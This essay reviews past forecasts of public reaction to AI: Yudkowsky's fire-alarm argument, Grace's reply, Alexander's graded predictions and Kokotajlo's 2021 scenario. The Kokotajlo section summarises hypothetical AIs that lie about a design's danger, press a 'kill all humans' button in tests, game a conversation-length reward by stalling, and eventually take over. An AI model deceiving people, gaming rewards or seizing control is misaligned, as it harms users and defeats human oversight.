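Katja Grace, who ran the surveys of AI researchers for AI Impacts, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She agreed with about half of his essay and did not strongly expect AGI to have a fire alarm. But she objected that people rarely escape danger because of an alarm, even when the danger is a fire.

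People often ignore fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and moved quickly once someone in a warden's vest told them to go. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals despite the smoke and the bells.

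Grace thought that when alarms do work, it is mostly for other reasons. They wake people up and make an unbearable noise. In schools and offices they also have authority, because anyone who stays behind will have to argue with the fire brigade. Sometimes they give a nervous person an excuse to look around for smoke, which is less embarrassing after a siren has gone off than when nobody else can smell it. An alarm can help one person a little in this way without convincing the whole building at once.

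Grace also found no event that served as an alarm for the hole in the ozone layer or the risks of early genetic engineering. A few scientists worried first, others argued with them, and concern grew until institutions acted. Of the events she looked at, the bombing of Hiroshima came closest to making the whole world take a danger seriously at once, but even then it was unclear what people should do in response, as they would leave a building when a fire alarm rings.

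In her account, people deal with possible danger by exchanging hints. One person casually asks whether anyone else can smell something. If another person sniffs and frowns, the first can sound more worried, but if the reply is a joke, the worry tends to fade. Embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. The first person to act matters most, because each person who leaves makes it easier for the next to leave.

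Later the two sides may form rival camps, and people can then express fear, or scorn for that fear, with their own side's approval. Grace gave climate change and Covid as examples. In September 2026, YouGov found a gap in fear of AI between American liberals and conservatives, which looks like another example.

Grace also questioned whether the students ignored the smoke because they were embarrassed to look afraid. Those who had ignored it told Latané and Darley that they had taken it for steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the others. This is weak evidence, because people can be wrong about their own motives. An earlier experiment by the same psychologists is stronger evidence. People who heard someone apparently having a seizure in another room were slower to help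 when they believed others could hear it too, even though none of those others could see what they did. Grace came to think that the presence of others makes people reluctant to do anything conspicuous, whether or not it would make them look scared.

One large gap in Grace's account is speed. The ozone layer thinned over years while scientists measured it, and nobody knows whether people will have that much time to respond to AI. Grace admitted that the usual exchange of hints "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge", and she suspected that coordinated action on AI would come too late. But she rejected the idea that people would wait for an alarm before acting.

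She also suggested that an event like "Stephen Hawking now says AI is a problem" would work more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo had, because a respected person would be taking responsibility for judging the danger.

### MIRI's surprise

Some of the best evidence against Yudkowsky's forecast comes from MIRI, which he founded. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) wrote that the public and policymakers had been more receptive than it had expected to arguments about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. MIRI was pleasantly surprised by the reception of Yudkowsky's February 2023 interview on the podcast *Bankless* and of his TIME article, which was the magazine's most visited web page for a week.

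MIRI's new chief executive had attended a Senate forum on AI, which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Senators and their staff took notes. MIRI wrote that it would not have predicted this at the start of the year.

MIRI described the change as a shift in the Overton window, the range of views that people can voice in public without seeming extreme. It named ChatGPT's release as one of the causes, and called the public statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio pivotal. ChatGPT got people's attention, and eminent scientists then made it respectable to be afraid, which is close to Grace's remark about Hawking.

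After years of putting research first, MIRI gave priority to policy and public communication, with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It did so partly because public interest had grown and partly because it had lost hope that researchers would learn to make such systems safe in time. One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that MIRI had more to offer through research and that substantial regulation was unlikely within one to three years.

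MIRI's surprise is fairly good evidence, because the organisation had little to gain from admitting that it had been too pessimistic about people. But it was also explaining a new strategy to its supporters, and a receptive public made that strategy sound more promising. Its expectations had also been very low. MIRI still thought policy work "very unlikely to save us" and wanted public opinion to move much further.

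Muehlhauser's 2014 projection fits these events better than Yudkowsky's, since prominent scientists spoke up and officials began to respond. Muehlhauser was right that the political response would come more slowly for AI than it had for global warming. From the level of awareness he described, global warming took roughly five to eight years to get a political response, and AI took about nine. He also foresaw that leaders would recognise the danger and fail to coordinate. But he made no forecast about the public, and he didn't mention that a popular product might prompt the scientists to speak up.

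### Was ChatGPT the alarm?

Some people concluded that Yudkowsky had been wrong. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) argued that writers on AI risk had long relied on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", and that 2023 had shown it to be false. Barnett pointed to the pause letter, the extinction statement, a congressional hearing, a British summit on AI safety and President Biden's executive order on AI. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy. The timing suggested to Barnett that the new language models had caused this attention, rather than any special push by campaigners.

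Barnett traced the mistake to Yudkowsky's picture of how AGI would be built. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky described a small team that goes into a basement with some new insights and comes out with an AI able to reprogram itself, which he called "a brain in a box in a basement". If AGI were built that way, the public would have nothing to react to until the last few weeks or hours. Instead, large companies have sold one improved model after another to anybody with an internet connection. Much of the disagreement about public reaction is therefore about whether AI develops in secret or in the open. Yudkowsky could have been right about how people behave in groups and still have forecast the wrong reaction because he expected the wrong kind of AI.

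By late 2023, some people who had long worried about AI had also begun to worry about too much alarm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread fear of AI, said in an interview discussed in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* that the world might overreact and never build AGI. He thought this was unlikely but would be a tragedy.

The best reply to Barnett is that people can pay attention to AI without agreeing to act. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an entry on the reference site AISafety.info, grants that ChatGPT had some features of an alarm, since it raised public awareness and was followed by a greater focus on safety. But the entry also lists feats that people once thought would show that AGI was near, such as playing Go, creating art and passing for human in conversation. AI has now done all of these, and people never widely agreed that any of them showed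 AGI was near. The entry's hypothetical example of an alarm is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, and no general agreement about AGI followed.

Experts also continued to disagree in public. On ChatGPT's third anniversary, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime AI critic, argued in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* (2025) that AGI was achievable but that large language models would not get there. AI has advanced a long way since then, but the only relevant point for Yudkowsky's argument is that a well-known expert could still hold that view at the time without seeming absurd.

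People also disagreed about what to do. People know to leave the building when they hear a fire alarm because they have practised it since childhood. Those who heard the warnings of 2023 could sign a letter for a six-month pause, support compulsory testing, buy shares in AI companies or start a rival laboratory. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) notes that protesters against superintelligence often make hedged demands, such as that companies commit to pausing if all the others do, and argues that such protests can attract only a limited number of people.

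Attention can also fade. After the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap model and the Stargate data-centre project made headlines in early 2025, Wilson complained that neither had prompted much coverage of safety, and that the major media had mostly stopped covering existential risk. Fear of extinction also dipped in YouGov's polls. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, one of the government actions that had impressed Barnett. But concern had recovered by 2026, which makes it hard to dismiss 2023 as a passing scare.

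*Warning shots* (2026) suggests that later advances might attract less notice because casual readers of the news may see only steady progress where specialists see enormous leaps. Similarly, to someone standing beside a racetrack, a car going 400 miles an hour looks much like one going 150. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about press releases in 2013. He may have been wrong about ChatGPT but closer to the truth about later models.

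In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) goes further and claims that most ordinary people and policymakers have never heard of AGI or the risk of extinction. He designed a campaign to tell them, so this helps justify his work. The claim is hard to reconcile with YouGov's polls on extinction, unless many respondents first heard of the idea in the poll question.

### Which claims held up

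The 2013 projection was wrong about the public. Tens of millions of people noticed that ChatGPT was different from Watson, and Americans' general concern about AI rose sharply within months. Worry about superhuman AI also spread beyond the same tiny group, as the signatures on the extinction statement showed. Yudkowsky had also expected that his preferred policies would not be considered. Governments have not adopted a halt, but the idea was discussed publicly in 2023.

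In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky mistakenly treated an AI that seems smart in conversation as practically the same thing as AGI, so he saw no useful interval between the two. ChatGPT seemed smart to a great many people but was not AGI, which left the public years to react before AGI existed. An advance in AI set off the wave of fear, not a film as he had expected, and the danger people feared was human extinction rather than something trivial. He also expected the heads of major research groups to keep publishing articles about the folly of such fears. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did keep dismissing them, but several of his counterparts signed the statement.

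Yudkowsky's view of expert forecasting has held up much better. Hinton told The New York Times in 2023 that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. ChatGPT also surprised the researchers who answered Grace's 2022 survey.

Yudkowsky's central claim also holds if it means that no event before AGI will produce general agreement that AGI is near and that it is time to act. ChatGPT did not produce such agreement. But hardly any danger in history has produced comparable agreement, as Grace found, and people have often acted on dangers without it. Read this way, the claim is probably true but much less alarming than it sounds.

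It is harder to say whether embarrassment still holds people back. "Humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist," Yudkowsky told the news site Semafor in September 2025 (Albergotti, 2025, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*). He was promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. A mainstream publisher published it under that title, so the embarrassment can't be as strong as it was in 2017.

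The events of 2023 do not show whether people will react in time, because nobody knows how far away AGI is. The public noticed early if AGI is decades away, but the alarm may have come too late to help if it is very close. The law of continued failure is also untested, because AI has not yet caused a disaster large enough to show whether governments would learn from one.

Yudkowsky now sounds less certain than he did in 2017 that no event would raise the alarm. In "Will there be warning shots?", part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares write that it isn't "an easy call" whether major events will raise more alarm about AI. They are more confident that the world is not prepared to make full use of such events if they come.

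## Scott Alexander's 2018 forecast of no change in public concern

Unlike Yudkowsky, the blogger Scott Alexander set a date by which his forecast could fail. In *Five More Years*, published on 15 February 2018 for the fifth anniversary of his blog, Slate Star Codex, he made a long list of predictions and promised to grade them on 15 February 2023, eleven weeks after ChatGPT's launch. One prediction was that worries about AI safety would occupy "about the same percent of the public imagination as today".

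### What he expected in 2018

Alexander made the prediction at the end of a paragraph about how people would receive progress in AI. He expected spectacular achievements that nobody would admit meant anything. When AI won at harder games, people would call it a parlour trick. If it became outstanding at translation, they would say that language was only a formal system. If it could produce images and stories on request, everyone would agree that this was nothing like real art. Yudkowsky had made much the same argument in 2013.

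Alexander also put probabilities on seven forecasts about AI, such as 80% that an ordinary person could hail a self-driving car in at least one American city. None of the seven was about the public. In the closest one, he gave a 50% chance that "AI risk as a field" would feel more widely accepted than in 2018, 40% that it would feel equally accepted and 10% that it would feel less accepted.

He expected the public to react strongly to some other technologies. In the same post he predicted that even a small scare over an engineered disease would set off a massive, panicky response. He also thought that cheap genetic scores for traits such as intelligence would cause a "Social Crisis" when people began checking their spouses' results. Five years later he judged that the genetic technology existed but had made "exactly zero waves". By contrast, it eventually became clear that he had underestimated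 how much people would care about AI.

### An A in February 2023

Alexander published his grades on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten (2023), a few days after the deadline. He gave himself an A for the AI section and wrote, "I think I nailed this." One of his two small quibbles was that AI safety concerns might occupy a "very slightly larger" share of the public imagination than before.

Alexander cited no poll. Pew's December 2022 survey supports his forecast. Monmouth's poll a month later does not, but Monmouth had last asked its question three years before he made the forecast, so some of the change could have come earlier. The A grade for public concern was generous but defensible.

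It is harder to defend for the claim that nobody would think the achievements signified anything broader. Microsoft had just made its big investment in OpenAI. Alexander himself evidently thought recent achievements signified something, since he wrote later in the same post that "We seem to be in the beginning of a slow takeoff", meaning a gradual climb towards superhuman AI.

Alexander published the grades about a month before the pause letter came out, and by August Pew's measure of general concern had jumped. If he had started his blog six months later and kept to the same five-year schedule, he would have had to mark the prediction wrong.

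The forecast was roughly right by its deadline. Alexander had set that date five years in advance, so he could not have chosen it to suit the outcome. Extending the deadline until the forecast failed would be unfair, because almost any prediction of no change eventually fails.

But the forecast's accuracy in February 2023 is only weak evidence that Alexander understood the public. Suppose another forecaster in 2018 had been certain that concern would jump within ten years, with every month equally likely. That forecaster would have given a 50% chance of no jump by February 2023, while someone who thought nothing would ever move the public would have given 100%. Five years without a jump therefore favoured the second view by only two to one, and the jump in the next six months all but ruled it out.

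Alexander noticed that some of his successful predictions had taken the form "things won't change", and he asked whether this was "picking up pennies in front of a steamroller", an investors' phrase for a bet that usually wins a little and occasionally loses a lot. One such prediction had already failed. In 2018 he gave a 1% chance that *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that protected abortion rights, would be substantially overturned by 2023. The court overturned it in 2022, and he gave his predictions on American politics an F.

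### Scoring the 50/40/10 forecast

Alexander judged that AI risk had become more widely accepted as a field, so the outcome was "more". With three possible outcomes, the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all of them, and it runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in something that didn't happen. His score was

(0.5 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42.

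A rival forecast is available for comparison. Bayesian Investor (2018), another blog, answered many of the same questions four days after Alexander posted them.

| Forecast | More | Same | Less | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Investor | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.26 |
| Alexander | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.42 |
| Equal odds | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 |
| Certain of no change | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.00 |

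Alexander scored better than a forecaster with no opinion would have, and a little better than he should have expected. He would have scored 0.62 if the outcome had been "same" and 1.22 if it had been "less", so if his probabilities were right, his average score would have been 0.58. But a single question can't show much skill, and Alexander judged this one himself by how accepted the field "subjectively feels".

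The score also doesn't measure his prediction about the public. A field is accepted when scientists, funders and officials treat it as serious work, which can happen while most people have never heard of it. In 2018 Alexander seems to have thought this the most likely outcome, with the field gaining acceptance and the public paying no more attention than before. His 40% for "same" therefore does not refer to public concern. He stated flatly that public concern would not change, without giving a probability, so that prediction has no Brier score.

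### A movement to restrict AI

The 2023 post also contained forecasts for 1 January 2028. When he wrote it, Alexander had seen ChatGPT, and screenshots of conversations with Microsoft's Bing chatbot had impressed him so much that he thought anyone who hadn't seen them was "light-years behind". He now expected "plenty of fire alarms" and, again without giving a probability, "more of a movement to ban or restrict AI".

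That forecast has come true. The pause letter came a few weeks later, and hunger strikes and lawsuits have followed in the years since. The movement could also recruit opponents of data centres. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports a Gallup finding that 48% of Americans strongly oppose having one built locally.

Astral Codex Ten's *Links For December 2025* (2025) describes how anti-tech liberals and conservatives defeated an attempt in Congress that June to stop states from passing their own AI laws. Some of the same people, joined by Republican state politicians, later helped keep a similar measure out of a defence bill. The post also mentions a new $50 million political fund that supports AI regulation.

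Alexander predicted in 2023 that people worried about extinction, himself included, would face awkward decisions about allying with "communists and other people I would usually dislike". By late 2025 he was quoting Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, on the "very real fear" that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. He thought the left in general was torn, because many on the left disliked AI so much that they wanted to believe every bad thing about it, including that it was a scam that would never work, and that belief made it hard to fear an AI takeover.

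He also gave probabilities for how campaigners against offensive AI output would treat campaigners against extinction, with a 25% chance that they would treat them as clear allies, 35% as clear enemies and 40% as something more complicated. The "complicated" outcome looks most accurate so far, though it is the hardest to prove wrong.

### AI and abortion as political issues

Alexander gave a 20% chance that AI would be a bigger political issue than abortion at the start of 2028, 20% that the two would be equal and 60% that AI would be smaller. Bayesian Investor's *5 Year Predictions* (2023), published within days of Alexander's forecast, gave 55%, 25% and 20% for the same three outcomes.

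Alexander also opened markets for several of his forecasts on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. Accrue's *Manifold Creator* listed the prices in June 2026. The abortion market is on whether AI will be "at least as big" an issue as abortion, so the fair comparison is between its price and the sum of each forecaster's figures for "bigger" and "equal".

| By 2028 | Alexander, 2023 | Bayesian Investor, 2023 | Market, June 2026 |
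|---|---|---|---|
| AI at least as big a political issue as abortion | 40% | 80% | 92% |
| 350,000 Americans regularly using an AI therapist or coach | 5% | 6% | 92% |
| 350,000 Americans regularly talking to an AI romantic companion | 33% | 40% | 87% |

Alexander conceded the abortion forecast in December 2025, writing "I fail my 2023 prediction". He had seen a chart from the pollster David Shor on how American opinion about AI was changing, and wrote that if the chart was to be taken seriously, AI was already a bigger issue than abortion, climate change or the environment.

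Alexander was a little hard on himself, since his forecast was about January 2028, still more than a year away, and events with a 20% chance sometimes happen. But if AI is the bigger issue on that date, his score will be 1.04, much worse than if he had given equal odds, and his rival's will be about 0.3.

AI could also overtake abortion as an issue without becoming a leading one. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gives an 85% chance that AI will be at least as big an issue as abortion by the end of 2028, but puts AI at about 30th on voters' list of concerns. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that in the November 2026 congressional elections, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy. That left at most about three in ten for all other issues, including AI and abortion.

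Part of the change may have come from abortion. Alexander wrote eight months after the end of *Roe v. Wade*, when abortion was unusually prominent, and he may have expected it to stay that way. One bettor in Manifold's market *In 2028, will AI be at least as big a political issue* thought the abortion debate had since reached a stalemate.

The market will resolve based on a mixture of election talk, money given to interest groups and the general political conversation. Another bettor, who had bet heavily on AI, made a rough guess that the two sides of the abortion debate had spent $250–500 million on the 2024 elections, and that groups on both sides of AI would spend about $200 million in 2026. Sceptics replied that abortion has single-issue voters and that politicians have to take a position on it, which wasn't yet true of AI. They have a point about votes, but AI has probably already caught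 up with abortion by the market's broader test.

### AI therapists

Alexander gave a 5% chance that at least 350,000 people in the United States, about one in a thousand, would talk at least monthly to an AI "advertised as a therapist or coach". He said he would judge that this had happened if a company reported such numbers, or if he heard about the practice as often as he would expect for something that common.

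The words "advertised as" make the prediction much harder to fulfill. Bayesian Investor gave it 6%, because the blog expected millions of people to use AI in therapy-like ways but thought companies would be too cautious to advertise a therapist. The Manifold market's 92% is for an easier question, since it drops the condition about advertising.

Millions of Americans have now used language models for mental health purposes. Stanford University's SPIRALS project cites a survey in which 24% of a representative sample of 2,000 American adults had done so, equivalent to more than 60 million people. The survey counted anyone who had ever used them this way, but if only 1% of those people did so every month, that would still be well over 350,000. Journalists have noticed too. KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* quotes an Arizona man who finds chatbots easier to confide in than his therapist.

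Most of these people are presumably using general chatbots, which wouldn't count under Alexander's wording. But some products claim to offer care. Stanford SPIRALS names the service 7cups and a "Licensed trauma therapist" on Character.AI, a site where people chat with invented characters. Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) tested five of the site's most-used "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters. Users can create such characters themselves, so it is debatable whether a company is advertising them. If these characters count, or if fitness and career coaches do, the 5% forecast has very probably failed already. If Alexander requires a company that openly markets an AI therapist and reports its numbers, the question is still open.

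## Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of a chatbot boom

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that people would be wildly excited about AI by 2023, largely because of chatbots. Alexander had expected in 2018 that they would shrug at every new thing AI could do. Kokotajlo was a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group concerned with the worst outcomes of advanced AI. He published his scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, on 6 August 2021, almost 16 months before ChatGPT came out. It came closer than any of the earlier forecasts to the mass use and excitement that followed, but few people in it are afraid of AI itself.

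### One year at a time

Kokotajlo began the scenario at an online workshop he organised with Katja Grace of AI Impacts. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) invited people to spend 25 and 26 June writing "plausible future histories of the world", then reading one another's and objecting to whatever seemed unlikely. They would then revise their stories and collect more objections. One of his sample objections was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) lists several purposes, such as checking that abstract views about AI, including predictions of human extinction, have a believable concrete version.

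Kokotajlo wrote the first half of the scenario at the workshop and the second, harder half afterwards. He told the journalist Jasmine Sun that it took roughly two months of half-time work, in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*.

Kokotajlo wrote an account of 2022, then assumed it had happened and asked what would follow in 2023. He did the same for each year up to 2026. Forecasters call this conditioning. He contrasted his method with that of most authors, who choose an ending and arrange the events that lead to it. Working forwards gives a writer less freedom to steer the story towards a moral.

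Because each year of the scenario is conditioned on the years before it, a mistake about one year carries over into the next. Kokotajlo wrote that he had often put down something that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of anything better, and that he expected the world to diverge quickly from his story. He challenged anyone who later held that divergence against him to produce a story they had written in 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. That is a reasonable way to compare forecasters, though readers without a story of their own can still ask which parts of his were wrong.

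In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview for the magazine Asterisk, Kokotajlo said he had arrived at the chatbots in his scenario by starting from programs that predict text and repeatedly asking what the obvious next step was. The first step was to train them to produce useful text, which gives a chatbot. The next was to let them write notes to themselves while working out an answer, and after that to have several of them check one another's work. He thought he had been lucky to get the years right.

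This reasoning is about the technology. It shows that companies could build chatbots, but not that anyone would want them.

### Chatbots that people pay for

In the scenario for 2022, OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have successors to GPT-3, trained on images as well as text, and have adapted them to answer questions or chat. The chatbots are erratic and of little practical use, and intellectuals consider them shallow, but "people are willing to pay for them since it's fun."

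Kokotajlo assumed that ordinary people would use a language model for amusement. Stanford's 2021 panel valued chat technology mainly for giving people a wider range of information. Amusement better explains ChatGPT's first weeks, when most visitors were trying it out. Kokotajlo was less accurate about payment, since ChatGPT was free at first and even in late 2026 had only about one paying subscription for every twelve weekly users.

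The scenario also has no single launch that causes a sensation; several companies have chatbots, and their audience grows. A reader in 2021 would have learned that chatbots would become popular, but not that one website might attract tens of millions of people in two months.

The day after he published the scenario, Kokotajlo learned that China already had a chatbot market worth $420 million a year, with 10 million active users. He added this in a note, along with an article's estimate that the global market was worth about $2 billion and would grow around 30% a year. He predicted that it would grow faster. Later he added a reference to Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot created by Microsoft.

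If the Chinese figures cover the same products, the average user brought in $42 a year. Kokotajlo did not know these figures when he wrote that people would pay for fun, so they are an independent check on his guess. They also show that a forecaster in 2021 could have found a popular chatbot by looking at China.

His prediction about growth was probably right too. At 30% a year, the global market would have reached about $3.4 billion in 2023. According to Collier, OpenAI alone was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2 billion a year by the end of 2023. Some of that money came from businesses using its models in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

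### "The hype is insane now"

Kokotajlo opened his account of the public mood in 2023 with "The hype is insane now." Everyone is talking about whether the models have common sense, and sceptics write "bitter thinkpieces" arguing that they don't. People expect AI assistants and companions to arrive any day. Investors pour money into start-ups, although most of the apps don't work yet. Kokotajlo compared the mood to the earlier excitement about self-driving cars and delivery drones.

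Kokotajlo's scenario predicted the attention to AI very well. The press, investors and politicians all talked about AI far more in 2023 than they had two years before, and arguments about whether chatbots understood anything were often bitter. Kokotajlo also correctly linked the excitement to chatbots, whereas Stanford's first panel had expected self-driving cars to shape public opinion.

However, nearly all the excitement in the scenario is about products. The people who become more worried in 2023 are those who already worked on AI risk or followed it closely. Almost half of them now expect "some sort of point-of-no-return" by 2030. Kokotajlo attributed this to new arguments and to the new models, particularly "the uncanny experience of conversing with their chatbot versions".

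Kokotajlo realised that talking to a chatbot could frighten someone, but in his scenario this happens only to people who had been thinking about dangerous AI for years. The rest of the public has similar conversations with the same chatbots and comes away excited or argumentative. In 2023, the newly worried actually included Geoffrey Hinton and, judging by Pew's surveys, many Americans who had previously felt equally concerned and excited about AI.

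### The hype fades

In the scenario's 2024, the excitement dies down because the promised products have not arrived. Chatbots are still fun for "a certain userbase", but growth has slowed because most people who would enjoy one already have one. Chatbots have also become slightly embarrassing, and a stereotype develops of a naive man in a basement whose only friend is a chatbot he thinks is conscious.

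ChatGPT's weekly users in fact more than tripled between November 2023 and November 2024. A dip like the one Kokotajlo described began in June 2023, when visits to the website fell, but it ended within months.

Kokotajlo's wrong forecast about chatbot growth in 2024 follows from his account of 2022, which treats chatbots as toys. A toy runs out of new customers once everyone who likes that sort of toy has tried it. He did expect chatbots to become useful, but not until 2026, when his examples include a user asking whether a cover letter sounds professional. People were already asking ChatGPT for that kind of help in early 2023. He correctly predicted that chatbots would be popular but underestimated how soon people would find them useful.

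In his scenario, nobody raises the alarm in 2024 because there are no obvious warning shots. The AIs "don't do any clever deceptions of humans", but they do make dumb mistakes, which their developers quickly correct. For instance, a company rewards a chatbot for long conversations, notices that it is stalling to keep people talking, and changes the reward.

Like Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo was thinking about what AIs would have to do before people became alarmed, and he seems to have assumed it would be something sinister. In spring 2023, Hinton and the other scientists warned the public because the models had become so capable so quickly, not because an AI had deceived anyone.

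### Alarming behaviour in 2025

By 2025 in the scenario, researchers question AIs about their intentions and set traps to see whether the AIs will act treacherously when it seems to benefit them. In certain situations, an AI will press a "kill all humans" button or lie about how dangerous a proposed design is. In others, it announces that it does not share human goals and explains how AIs like it will soon kill everyone. The press covers these results with sensational headlines.

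In the scenario, nobody is really shocked, because researchers can also set up situations in which the AI refuses to press the button or argues that Islam is true. Kokotajlo concluded that AI behaviour is so erratic that people can cherry-pick evidence for almost any view.

This obstacle is different from the fear of looking foolish that Yudkowsky described. In Kokotajlo's scenario for 2025, even people willing to sound alarmist could have a good reason to ignore the latest experiment. He told Collier that he meant the remark about Islam as a "control group". If an AI will say anything when pushed hard enough, its readiness to press the button means little. He had since tried to get ChatGPT to tell him that Islam was true, and mostly succeeded after "a lot of coaxing".

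Collier thought this part of the forecast had come true, because researchers published many such experiments in 2025 and people argued about what they meant. Sun had noticed the same resemblance and said it was often hard to tell whether headlines about deceptive AI were clickbait.

The polls fit less well. Americans' general concern about AI stayed level that year, as one would expect if nothing shocked them, but in YouGov's polls, concern about AI causing human extinction rose in the first half of the year. The experiments may have had nothing to do with that rise, but "nobody is shocked" is still a poor description of the public's reaction to AI.

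### Hundreds of millions of users

In the scenario, "the age of the AI assistant has finally dawned" by 2026. The hype returns, share prices soar and commentators announce a Fourth Industrial Revolution. Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots, mostly for help with things like what to wear or which toothpaste to order. Most also have at least a few open-ended conversations for fun, and many begin to treat a chatbot as a friend.

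This is the scenario's most impressive statement about mass adoption, since it gives a rough number and a year and describes ordinary people using chatbots by choice. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "slightly underestimated" how far AI would spread through society, because the number of people talking to chatbots was "already billions". That count was generous, since OpenAI did not announce its first billion active users until July 2026, but he was right that his forecast had been a little low.

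Kokotajlo was wrong about what would make the assistants appealing. He had imagined a companion that played video games with its user and learned new ones every month. In the interview he said he should have done some rough calculations first. Processing the images from a game is very expensive, and a chatbot that could play *Minecraft* would not bring OpenAI much more revenue.

In the scenario's 2026, people ask chatbots millions of times a day what it is like to be a chatbot. Some believe they are talking to a person, some want to expose the machine as shallow, and others are curious. Companies try to make their chatbots deny having feelings, but users find those answers boring and look for ways around them. The chatbots that please people most say that some things are painful for them, that the system is rigged, and that they want humans and AIs to live together in harmony. Users share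 these conversations widely, and more people ask the same questions. Kokotajlo called this "chatbot class consciousness", after the Marxist term for workers' awareness of their common interests.

He thinks this passage shows the value of writing scenarios. He told Sun that he would not have thought about the subject if he hadn't been going year by year and asking what would happen once everyone was talking to chatbots. But he told Collier that the passage was partly right and partly wrong, and that he had probably put too much weight on market forces. Companies did move away from the flat denials of the early chatbots, but in different directions. Anthropic, for example, has tried to give its chatbot a virtuous character, while OpenAI has presented its own more as a tool.

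De Garis had also imagined people talking to machines that improved with every model, and he expected the owners to start wondering where the improvement would stop. The users in Kokotajlo's scenario have similar conversations and become fascinated, and some sympathise with the machine. Neither man had evidence about which reaction would be more common. Surveys since 2023 suggest that de Garis predicted the general mood more accurately, though regular AI users have become more hopeful than other people.

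### A movement against propaganda

Kokotajlo's scenario for 2024 includes a "growing, bipartisan movement of people concerned about these trends", meaning propaganda and censorship. In the scenario, Russia uses language models to flood social media with fake supporters. Political campaigns train models on polling data to find out which articles shift opinion. Social networks use AI to scan posts for hate speech, and then to nudge users away from writing it.

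With Russia's encouragement, the movement soon splits between people who fear censorship and people who fear Russian interference. By 2026 various countries have passed laws against AI propaganda, but the laws are patchy and often badly enforced. The internet has broken up into territories run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. People say it is a miracle that the United States is not in a civil war.

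By 2026 the public in the scenario is angry about many things, but not about the building of more powerful machines, and no movement against AI ever appears. Nobody calls for a pause, and no artist sues over training data. Companies build a "bewildering" number of chip factories without local opposition. Workers who lost their jobs to automation are mentioned once, in brackets, as some of the losers from a boom that is "not that different from what happened many times in history".

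In a comment written soon after ChatGPT's launch, Kokotajlo said that when he published the scenario, his median date for advanced AI was about 2029. He had also begun an account of 2027, in which AI takes over the world, but left it unfinished because he found the takeover confusing to write about and wanted to get the earlier years online. He suspected that many readers who thought such AI was more than 20 years away had found his story plausible without noticing where it was heading.

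In the full story, people are still arguing over censorship a year before they lose control of the planet. This makes the absence of a movement against AI harder to excuse as an oversight. McKinsey's economists had no reason to discuss protests, but Kokotajlo wrote at length about what the public was arguing over, and he stated outright that evidence of dangerous AI would not shock people. He never predicted that there would be no opposition to AI, but anyone who relied on his scenario would have been surprised by the opposition in the spring of 2023.

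The movement Kokotajlo did predict was a response to propaganda, which turned out to be a smaller threat than he had feared. "I think I basically missed this," he told Collier. He had seen technology companies take sides in political arguments in 2021 and assumed they would keep doing so with better tools, driving conservatives to build their own internet. In the scenario, Mormons create one with its own email and payment systems. In reality, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and many companies became more neutral or supported Donald Trump. Kokotajlo added that he was still very unsure how much influence automated accounts have, since the people who run them do not publish their results.

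Collier pointed out that misinformation was a common theme of bold AI predictions in 2021. YouGov's polls show that Americans worry about it, but this worry has not produced a movement comparable to the one in the scenario. The opposition that did form has been about livelihoods, data centres and the danger of AI itself.

### How well it scored

Kokotajlo first judged his own scenario in that same comment. He had been "feeling mildly bad about my chatbot-centered narrative" a month earlier, but after seeing how people received ChatGPT, he thought things were "basically on trend". He was working at OpenAI by then, though he said most of what had changed his mind about the pace of AI was public information.

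In a further comment, Kokotajlo admitted that he had expected the models available in December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were. Even so, the technology's popularity mildly surprised him. A chatbot did not need to be as good as he had supposed to attract a mass audience.

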